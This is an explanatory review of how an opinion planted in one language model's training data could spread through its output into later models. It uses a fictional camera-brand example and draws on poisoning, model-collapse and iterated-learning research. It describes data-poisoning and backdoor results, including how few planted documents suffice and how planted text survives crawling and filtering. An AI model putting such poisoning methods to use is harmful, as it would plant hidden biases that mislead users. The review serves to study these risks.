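# How opinions planted in one language model could spread through its output into later models

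## How an opinion planted in one model could reach the next

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, most of it copied from the public web. Some of that web text now comes from language models, so later models can learn from the output of earlier ones. If someone deliberately gives a model a leaning towards a product, a person or a political position, its answers will tend to reflect that leaning. Some of those answers will end up online or in a dataset, and a later model trained on them may adopt the same leaning.

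Orlick and Tavant are two fictional camera makers whose cameras are about equally good. A language model asked which to buy recommends each half the time. Then someone who wants Orlick to sell slips many texts praising Orlick over Tavant into the model's training data, and the model starts to recommend Orlick in 70 answers out of 100. A travel site uses the model to write buying guides. A year later, another company trains a new model on a copy of the web that includes those guides. The new model might recommend Orlick more often than the old one did, just as often, or barely more than half the time.

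### Planting a preference

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge corpus of text, adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets slightly better at predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size of the training data at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages, which grows by three to five billion pages a month. A program called a crawler fills the archive by automatically visiting web addresses and saving what it finds. Developers filter these pages heavily and add text from other sources.

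A base model, which has only been through pretraining, can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to act as an assistant. The model first learns from example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually from pairs of answers in which a person or another program has marked the better one (preference training). Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. OLMo 3, an openly documented model, has a pretraining corpus of 4.05 terabytes and a fine-tuning set of 3 gigabytes, according to Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025).

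Researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately inserting text into training data. Much of their work concerns backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) produce gibberish after a trigger, regardless of how much clean text the models were also trained on. A planted preference for Orlick has no trigger and shows whenever anyone asks about cameras, so ordinary users will draw it out without knowing that it is there. The figure of 250 probably does not apply to such a preference, because texts praising Orlick compete with every honest review of either brand, while a made-up trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus.

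*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) showed that a model can pick up a planted preference that needs no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Some of this text consisted of invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one real brand to its competitor, such as HP printers to Epson printers. After full post-training, the models still favoured the planted brands more often than clean models did, on questions that the planted text had not included.

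In a later study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three of the same brand pairs and measured the models before and after fine-tuning. Their largest base model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. It still did so 63.7% of the time when planted text made up only one token in 100,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept under 15%. But Zhang and colleagues had found that the preference survived a different post-training recipe in models several times larger, so size alone cannot explain whether it persists. On this evidence, it is easy to plant a preference in a base model but much harder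 to be sure that it will reach the finished assistant.

### The links between two models

Seven things have to happen for the camera preference to pass through the web into a later model. Someone must ask the first model about cameras, and the model must favour Orlick in its answer. Somebody must then publish the answer, a crawler must copy the page, and the corpus builder's filters must keep it. Finally, the later model must learn the preference from the page, and post-training must leave that preference in place.

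A planted opinion may fail to spread because few people ask the model about its subject. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, took more than 4.3 million prompts from datasets that developers use for training and checked how many touched on the subjects of several typical poisoning attacks. The share was never above 0.24%. When the researchers used poisoned models to generate training data from such prompts, less than 0.1% of it contained planted content. They argue that poisoning the first model more heavily would not help, because whoever plants the opinion does not choose the prompts. But a camera review site prompts its model almost entirely about cameras. A preference that is very rare in machine-written text as a whole could therefore still be common in machine-written text about cameras, which is where a later model would learn about Orlick.

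The answer must also express the preference, and must then be used outside the conversation. A model that recommends Orlick 70 times in 100 still recommends Tavant the other 30 times, and it may give a balanced comparison when asked for one. Most chat answers reach only one reader. The answers that matter here are the ones somebody turns into a buying guide, a product description or a forum post.

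Crawlers miss a good deal of what is online, sometimes for trivial reasons. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for known propaganda sites, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes several different outcomes:

- Sites from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's program does not run. The archive held the pages, but those that the researchers checked contained no article text.
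- The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian site, Reliable Russian News. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, nonetheless failed to continue the site's articles when given their opening lines.
- Common Crawl had saved one article by the Russian broadcaster RT at least 17 times in 2023. The same Llama model reproduced it almost word for word.

The failure with Reliable Russian News is weaker evidence than it looks. A model generally has to be trained on a text many times before it can recite it word for word, and it can absorb the slant of pages that it cannot recite.

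Graf and colleagues put numbers on the crawling and filtering links by simulating what would happen to a short comment placed on a random web page. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Of comments inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page into plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that held them then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that the comment ends up in a training corpus is the product:

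0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The travel site in the camera example owns its pages, so the first of these factors would not apply and the filters would be the main obstacle. The filters check whether a page looks like decent English prose, not whether it is fair to Tavant. Pages with ordinary human comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

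Developers can filter slanted text out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened Russian-language web text by topic to keep out state propaganda. Without such filtering, a large amount of state media text can enter a corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, a widely used corpus built from web crawls. Developers seem unlikely to screen for excessive praise of a camera, which attracts less scrutiny than government propaganda.

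The best evidence that a later model learns from such text comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another corpus derived from Common Crawl, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share reached nearly 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread by copying. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on scripted articles, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled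 news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The study is evidence only for the later links in the chain, because the slanted text came from a state's press offices rather than a language model.

Machine-written text can have the same kind of effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had language models write millions of documents about AI systems that behave well, then added them to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where they made up about 1% of the total. On questions that offered an AI assistant an acceptable and a harmful course of action, the model's choice of the harmful one fell from 45% to 9%. Models' beliefs about established facts seem harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports experiments that continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements. When these made up 10% of the new text, the models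 preferred the false answer in only 5–9% of cases; at 50% the figure was 27–33%, and the change tended to come suddenly after a long period of stability. A model's view of a little-known camera brand that barely appears in its training data is likely to be easier to change than its belief in a fact that appears there thousands of times.

The studies disagree most about post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the difference between the altered and unaltered models survived it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the altered model chose the harmful action 9% of the time and the unaltered one 34%. Yet a model trained on extra documents about *badly* behaved AI also behaved better than the unaltered one after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their finished versions and concluded that post-training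 creates geopolitical bias. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, went from near neutrality on China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent concede that their forced-choice questions might miss a leaning that a base model has but does not show. Ceron and colleagues, who looked at domestic policy issues, found a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between the stances in training corpora and those of the models, already present in most of the base models. A correlation over eight issues does not prove that the corpora caused the stances, but it fits poorly with the idea that pretraining has no political effect. The result closest to the camera example comes from Graf and colleagues, whose fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference even though the data was not designed to remove it.

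### Other ways from one model to another

The open web is the longest route, but a developer can also train a new model directly on answers collected from an existing one. This is called distillation when the aim is to pass the abilities of a "teacher" model to a "student". The answers don't have to be published or crawled, and whoever collects them also picks the prompts. Experiments on subliminal learning have shown that some traits can pass through data that never mentions them, so leaving cameras out of the prompts may not stop a preference about them from spreading.

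One deployed case shows how reusing a model's outputs can reinforce a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Answers containing the word then went into fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, used the word even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, but its account does not separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the original reward. The case also differs from a planted opinion because nobody introduced the habit deliberately, and a verbal tic is simpler than an opinion.

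The remaining route is through people. Someone asks a model for advice, becomes convinced that Orlick makes the better camera, and says so in a review written without a machine's help. A filter that removed all machine-written text would keep that review. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Ceron and colleagues cite experiments in which language models shifted users' political beliefs, and an estimate that roughly one in eight eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. For the opinion to reach a later model this way, though, the person must also write it down where a crawler will find it.

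### Amplification, maintenance and decay

Each round in which a model learns, produces text and so helps to train a successor is one model generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use three words for what can happen to a trait from one generation to the next. Amplification means that it gets stronger, maintenance that it stays about level, decay that it weakens. If the first model recommends Orlick in 70 answers out of 100, a successor at 85 shows amplification and one at 55 shows decay. Small differences may be noise, so Roe and colleagues set a threshold. With s(M) as a model's score for the trait on a 100-point scale, they compute for each generation j

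Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed),

where M_seed is the model in which they planted the trait. They count a run as amplification only if Δⱼ reaches at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later.

Decay is measured against the first poisoned model, so a preference can decay without disappearing. A successor that scores 55, for example, is still five points from even-handed. A preference that weakens at every step may also spread from one model to ten.

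Hardly any study follows a planted opinion through all the links, and the kinds of evidence differ in which of them they test.

| Kind of evidence | Links it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | All of them, as assumed quantities | Whether real models and real corpora match the assumptions |
| Experiments over several model generations | Answering and learning, many times over | Publication, crawling and filtering, because researchers hand each model's text straight to the next |
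| One-step transfer experiments | Answering, learning and sometimes post-training | Whether the effect grows or fades in later generations |
| Measurements of the web and of training corpora | Publication, crawling and filtering | Whether the text changes any model |
| Observation of deployed models | The end result | Which link, or which route, produced it |
| Experiments on people | The human route | Whether people publish the opinions they absorb |

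## Mathematical models of the loop

Whether a preference for Orlick grows or fades over several model generations depends on how much of the text about cameras comes from models that already favour Orlick, and on how strongly a new model responds to that text. The formula below combines these two factors. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it gives a rough idea of when a planted opinion would grow.

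### A simple recurrence

Let x be the shift in a model's preference, in percentage points away from an even split. A model that recommends Orlick in 55 answers out of 100 has x = 5. The shift in the next model depends on three other quantities:

- s, the synthetic share, is the fraction of the training text about cameras that language models wrote.
- m is the fraction of that synthetic text that comes from models with the planted preference.
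- k, the gain, is the number of points by which the new model's answers lean for each point of lean in its training text.

Suppose that human writers and unaffected models treat the two brands evenly. The training text about cameras then leans towards Orlick by s·m·x points on average, and the next model leans k times as much:

x(next) = s·m·k·x

A formula like this, which calculates each value from the previous one, is called a recurrence. The shift shrinks if s·m·k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

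If s = 0.25, m = 1 and k = 1.4, models wrote a quarter of the text about cameras, all of those models favour Orlick, and a new model amplifies any lean in its training text by 40%. The product is 0.35, so a shift of 5 points falls to 1.75 points in the next model and 0.61 in the one after. The preference fades despite the amplification because three quarters of the text is neutral.

This is a one-off plant, where the planted text reaches only the first model. If the pages praising Orlick stay online, every later crawl collects them again. Each new model then gets a shift of d points directly from those pages, on top of what it picks up from older models:

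x(next) = d + s·m·k·x

As long as the product is below 1, the shift settles at the level where x(next) equals x:

x = d / (1 − s·m·k)

With d = 5 and the same numbers as before, the shift goes from 5 to 6.75 to 7.36 and levels off near 7.7. The loop makes the final shift a little over half again as large as the planted pages alone would. Many real cases would fall between the two formulas, because the first model's own buying guides may also stay online for years.

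If models wrote 80% of the text about cameras, the product would be 1.12 and even a one-off shift would grow, from 5 points to 5.6 and then 6.27. It would double in about six generations and pass 50 points after 21. But at 50 points the model already recommends only Orlick, so the shift can't grow further and the gain must fall at some point.

The table shows what happens if only 30% of the synthetic text comes from affected models. The gain is 1.4 throughout, and both kinds of planted opinion start at 5 points.

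| s | m | s·m·k | One-off plant, next two generations | Lasting plant settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.75, then 0.61 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.53, then 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.12 | 5.6, then 6.27 | never settles |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.336 | 1.68, then 0.56 | 7.5 |

If m is 0.3, a planted preference could grow only with a gain above 4.2 when the synthetic share is 80%, or above 13 when the share is 25%.

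### When developers train on each other's output

The last row of the table understates the risk because it assumes that the unaffected models stay unaffected. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) analyses a more realistic arrangement, in which several developers each supply an equal part of the new public text and all of them train on the resulting mixture along with their older data. In this arrangement, an affected model passes some of its preference to every other model in the next generation.

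Suppose again that s = 0.8 and k = 1.4, and that the affected models wrote 30% of the synthetic text. In the next generation, every developer's model has a shift of 1.68 points. All the synthetic text then comes from models with a slight preference for Orlick, so m rises to 1, and the shift grows to 1.88 and then 2.11 points over the following two generations. Having many developers dilutes the preference once but doesn't stop it from growing afterwards. To hold m at 0.3, the other developers would have to keep removing the slanted text or training the preference away.

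The location of the planted text also matters. If the text is in one company's private data, m starts out small. If it is on public web pages that every developer crawls, all their models may pick up the preference at the same time.

Vu and colleagues studied linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and derived a recurrence of the same form as the one for a lasting plant, with a matrix (a table of numbers) in place of s·m·k. The models converge if the matrix's spectral radius, which governs its long-run growth, is below 1. Vu and colleagues gave conditions under which this holds whenever each update reuses some of the original real data. With only synthetic data, the random error increases in every generation.

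### Taori and Hashimoto's data feedback loops

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), published before ChatGPT's release, gives a version of the formula for a planted opinion that lasts. It studies what happens when a model's own labels end up in the training data of later models. In each round, people label h new examples, the latest model labels another g, and a new model trains on all the data collected so far.

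Their result depends on a condition that they call consistent calibration. A training method satisfies it if the bias in a model's output differs, on average, from the bias in its training data by no more than a fixed amount δ, whatever the labels in that data are. If δ also doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the difference between the model's bias and the original human bias can never exceed

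δ·(h + g)/h = δ/(1 − s),

where s is the model-labelled share of the new examples. This is the lasting-plant formula with a gain of 1. Each round of training adds at most δ points of new bias and passes on the old bias without exaggerating it. When models label half of the new examples, the total can reach at most 2δ, and when they label 80% it can reach 5δ.

They illustrate the condition with pictures of health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, in a dataset that labels two thirds of them as nurses. A model that always gives the most likely label labels them all as nurses. This increases the lean from 17 percentage points above an even split to 50, a gain of about 3. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned still labels two thirds of them as nurses, so its gain is 1.

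Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings. In one, an image classifier began with a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points with 80% model-labelled data, and by 0.3 points with 50%. In another, a system labelled people in photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of them as women, and after 16 rounds this had risen to 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. Here δ was about 20 points, so the bounds were above 100% and ruled nothing out. The simple recurrence does better, because the first model doubled the lean towards women from 20 points above an even split to 40, and a gain of 2 is high enough at either synthetic share for the bias to keep growing until it nears the ceiling.

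In the third test, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds and produced 80% of the new text. When it drew words more or less at random from its own probabilities, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%, and the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. Toxicity fell by about 3 points, so a loop can also reduce a trait.

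All of these biases were accidental, and the models were tiny by current standards. The experiments are still good evidence that the same share of synthetic training data can be harmless or harmful depending on how a model turns its probabilities into text.

### Drift by chance

The recurrence follows averages, but a view can spread or disappear by chance. Suppose that 5 out of 100 documents about cameras favour Orlick. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new documents, which replace the old ones. Of these, 3 or 8 might happen to favour Orlick, and the next model starts from that number. Population geneticists use the same process, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe gene variants that neither help nor harm their carriers. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) showed that text follows this process exactly if each model only learns how common each word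 is and draws new words at those rates.

If a view has share p and the model writes M documents, then in the next generation

expected share = p, variance = p(1 − p)/M, chance of immediate loss = (1 − p)^M.

If 5 of 100 documents express the view, that share typically changes by about 2 percentage points in a generation, and the view has a 0.6% chance of vanishing in a single generation. Over many generations the share changes at random until it reaches 0 or 100%, where it stays. Because the expected share never changes, the view has a 5% chance of taking over and a 95% chance of vanishing.

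Random drift takes extremely long to reduce diversity when the number of documents is realistic. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. Under pure drift with n items, this probability is multiplied on average by (1 − 1/n) each generation. It takes about 69 generations to halve with 100 documents and roughly 690,000 with a million. Replacing only part of the corpus slows the process further. In Riis's model, replacing a quarter of the text instead of all of it cuts the variance to a sixteenth, for the same number of newly written items. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk whose steps would disappear with unlimited samples. Drift might decide whether models recommend a product with a handful of reviews, but it is much too slow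 to shift their views on a major political party.

A few new human documents in each generation are enough to stop any view from taking over completely. Gilestro finds that if r human documents join a much larger number of machine-written ones in each generation, diversity settles at about 2r/(2r + 1) of its level in the human source. One document per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however much synthetic text surrounds them. This is compatible with the recurrence, where the share of human text matters and the number of documents does not, because the drift formula describes whether different views survive, while the recurrence describes how far the average leans. Ten honest reviews of Tavant among a million guides praising Orlick may keep Tavant from disappearing from later models' output without removing the next model's bias toward Orlick.

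Gilestro sees the same rule in Souly and colleagues' backdoor result, although a planted brand preference, unlike a trigger phrase, must compete with other text.

### Does repeated learning favour a planted opinion?

Pure drift assumes that a learner has no leanings of its own. Cognitive scientists have long studied learners that do, in chains where each person learns from the previous person's output. They call this iterated learning. The learners in their theories are usually Bayesian: they begin with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible rule before they have seen any data, and adjust it as data comes in. If h is a rule and d the data,

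P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h)·P₀(h).

The term P₀(h) is the prior, and p(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data if the rule is true.

An invented example shows how the prior can erase a preference. A learner has to choose between two rules, "recommend each brand half the time" and "recommend Orlick 70% of the time", and its prior makes the even-handed rule four times as likely. It then receives ten answers from an older model, seven of which recommend Orlick. These answers are about 2.3 times as probable under the Orlick rule, which isn't enough to overcome the prior, so the learner settles on the even-handed rule and passes that on. With 100 answers in the same proportions, the evidence would favour the Orlick rule by more than 3,000 to one, and the preference would survive. The prior therefore has the most influence when each generation passes on little text about a subject.

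Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if each learner picks a rule at random according to its updated probabilities, the chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever data it started from (summarised in Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*). In the camera example, a long chain would follow the Orlick rule a fifth of the time. In a related experiment, chains of people learned a relationship between two quantities and arrived at a straight, rising line within one to four generations, regardless of the relationship the first person had seen.

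The process becomes winner-take-all if each learner adopts the most probable rule. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved for this case that if all generations of language models share the same prior, the chain eventually settles on a rule at a peak of that prior. The peak may be only local, meaning that the rule is more probable than similar rules but not the most probable of all. With a filter between generations, the chain instead settles on a peak among the rules that pass the filter.

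To test this, the researchers gave models a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. In each generation, the model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples for the next. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made rules with the screen off more likely from the start. Without any filter, the final rule had the screen off in 90% of runs with Claude 3 Haiku, and in 70% and 80% with two versions of GPT-3.5. It did so in only 20% of runs with Mixtral, an open model, so the favoured answer doesn't always become the most common. The models' weights never changed, because all the learning happened in the prompt.

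Ren and colleagues also updated a model's weights over several rounds, using another model to judge its answers. The answers became longer and longer, which fits the theory. But a judge that favors long answers would have the same effect, so the experiment cannot show that the model's prior was responsible.

Whether a planted preference belongs to the prior depends on how a developer builds the next model. If a company fine-tunes its poisoned model on the model's own answers, and starts every round from the same poisoned weights, the preference for Orlick is part of the prior, and repeated learning can strengthen it. The same may happen when many developers build on one open base model that already favours Orlick.

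If the next developer starts from random weights, the preference exists only in the training text. The prior is then whatever the model's design and training method make easy to learn, and neither favours one camera brand over another. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a preference planted once to strengthen, and some reason to expect it to fade. But planted pages that stay online supply the same evidence to every generation, so they act much like a shared prior even for models trained from scratch.

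Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the influence of the starting text can fade over generations. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters over ten generations, always beginning from the same pretrained model, so that only the text passed from one generation to the next. One chain started from ordinary writing and another from artificial, perfectly regular sentences. On a measure of how systematically a sentence's form follows its meaning, the artificial chain started at 0.52, while the ordinary one never rose above 0.47. After ten generations, they scored 0.33 and 0.31 respectively. This result may not apply to opinions, which are very different from sentence structure, and a general loss of quality could also have brought the two scores together.

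Drift and the pull of a prior are closely related. *Words as alleles* showed that when Bayesian learners pass on how often people use each variant of a word, the process is mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. *Neutral evolution* (2011) cautions that this equivalence depends on the prior and on how the learner draws its conclusions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, so language models may not fit either theory well.

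### Where the assumptions fail

The gain almost certainly varies, although the recurrence holds it constant. It must fall as a preference nears 100%, and it also differs between systems. When Gilestro trained small networks on their own output, the ones that produced sequences spread their probability too widely and lost diversity more slowly than they would have through drift alone. An image model instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations.

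For language models, decoding settings and preference training can raise the gain, while other post-training can lower it. If fine-tuning left 40% of a planted shift, as it did in the smallest model that Graf and colleagues tested, a gain of 1.4 would fall to 0.56. A preference planted once would then fade even if affected models had written all the text about cameras.

What a model learns about one subject can also affect how it handles another. Vu and colleagues ran 15 generations with three small language models, two specialising in science questions and one in arithmetic. Learning from one set of science questions also helped with the other. Similarly, a preference for Orlick cameras could spread to Orlick lenses and back again. Suppose that each point of preference for the cameras produces 0.6 points of preference for the cameras and 0.5 points for the lenses in the next generation,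 and that each point of preference for the lenses produces 0.6 points for the lenses and 0.5 points for the cameras. Either preference would fade without the other, but if both start with equal shifts, each grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation.

The recurrence also leaves out filtering. Riis distinguishes drift from selection, which happens whenever publishers, ranking systems or corpus builders favour some texts over others. For example, a travel site that earns a commission on Orlick cameras might publish 90% of the guides that recommend Orlick and 60% of those that recommend Tavant. If its model recommends Orlick 55% of the time, about 65% of the published guides will do so. The shift from an even split has tripled, from 5 percentage points to 15, before any new model has trained on the guides. A laboratory measurement of the gain would not include this increase.

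Filters can also reduce a bias. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had models make up acronyms over several generations, starting from 20 examples, 4 of which were common words. About 94% of the later acronyms were common words when there was no filter, compared with 25% when the models could learn only from the uncommon ones. To filter text about cameras this way, a corpus builder would first need to know which brand the text favoured.

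Finally, the recurrence assumes that human writers stay neutral, although they too may be learning from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a loop between one AI system and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same number. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and the people give the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. They don't realise that the answer already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The critical value is

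(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ = 1,

which plays the same part as s·m·k = 1 in the recurrence. In simulations at 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth. At 1.1 it settled on a false value in every run, even though each person kept collecting fresh evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But people probably give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and their basic model leaves out fact-checking and anything that the AI learns independently of its users.

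## How decoding and preference training exaggerate a model's leanings

Decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, can make the most likely answer appear more often than its probability. This effect, called sharpening, is one way the gain in the recurrence can exceed 1. Preference training and users' choices about which answers to keep can have a similar effect.

### Temperature

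A setting called the temperature, T, controls how the decoder picks each token. The decoder raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1, it samples tokens with the model's original probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, always picks the most likely one.

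Suppose that a model must answer with one of two brand names, each a single token, and gives Orlick a probability of p. The chance that it writes "Orlick" is then

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Sampling at temperature T multiplies the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1/T. Near an even split, the gain in the shift away from 50% is also about 1/T. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that had learned the proportions in its training text exactly would have a gain of roughly 1.4, as in the earlier examples.

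| Model's probability for Orlick | Output at T = 0.7 | Output at T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |

With two brands, sharpening amplifies a planted preference only if the model already favors the planted brand, and otherwise suppresses it. If planted texts raise Orlick's probability from 2% to 10%, the output at T = 0.5 would show almost no effect.

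When there are more than two brands, the leading brand can gain without starting from a majority. If Orlick has 30% and seven rivals have 10% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises Orlick to 56%. At moderate temperatures, a close runner-up can also take share from the small brands, but greedy decoding always picks the leader.

Users of current models often cannot control this sharpening. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models the same short questions, then repeated them with the temperature set to 0. For 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the setting did not change how much the answers varied. A travel site that uses one of these models gets whatever sharpening the provider has built in.

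### Opinions that take more than one token

The formula is exact when a single token decides the brand and the earlier words don't influence it. In a longer answer, the opening often affects the conclusion, and lowering the temperature can then reverse a preference.

For example, suppose that 40% of a model's answers begin with "Honestly" and always recommend Orlick. The other 60% begin with "Both" and recommend Orlick a quarter of the time and Tavant the rest. Orlick gets 55% of the recommendations overall. At T = 0.5, the share of answers that begin with "Both" rises to 69%, and only 10% of those recommend Orlick, so Orlick's overall share falls to 38%. Under greedy decoding, every answer begins with "Both" and recommends Tavant.

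*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature differs from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to openings with many unlikely continuations, while sharpening complete answers favours openings with a few likely ones. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the less predictable token make up 30.8% of the output at a temperature of 0.5, but 21.3% after the equivalent sharpening of complete answers.

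Both methods compare wordings rather than opinions, and a recommendation of Orlick can be worded in thousands of ways. For a full buying guide, it is therefore safer to count recommendations in text generated at the temperature in use than to calculate them from the formula.

### Why preference training narrows the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers for preference training favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no more useful, a tendency that the researchers call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward for an answer y as

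r(y) = u(y) + α·log π(y),

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, π(y) is its probability before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original model. The best possible model under this reward and penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, only the power γ affects their relative frequencies. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution over complete answers as a temperature of 1/γ would sharpen the distribution over single tokens. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and a 55% preference for one of two equally useful answers becomes 60%.

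To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't give the size of γ, because they use likelihood per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

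Typicality bias is also unlikely to help Orlick. The formula uses the base model's probabilities as a stand-in for what raters find familiar. Planted text makes praise of Orlick more probable in the model without making it more familiar to the raters, who may know Tavant better. The bias would favour Orlick if the raters had seen the same campaign, or if the rater were another language model with the same preference.

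Much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, write poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. The "Think" version, whose fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. The "Instruct" version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. Typicality bias in preference data therefore cannot fully explain the narrowing.

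Fine-tuning also does not have to narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on real answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform: two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two people. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate of matching. A developer might reduce the sharpening in the same way by fine-tuning on many people's honest camera recommendations.

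### When preference training changes the favourite

Preference training can also change which answer a model gives most often. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Each model chose from short lists of brands that included the one models usually name first in a category and the one they usually recommend. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, moved the models' choices towards the recommended brand by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points.

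The models are very unlikely to have learned these brand recommendations from examples. In the 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3, the preferred answer to a request for advice in these categories named the recommended brand only three times. The brands that gained most tended to be less obvious choices for the base model, the opposite of what typicality bias predicts, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23).

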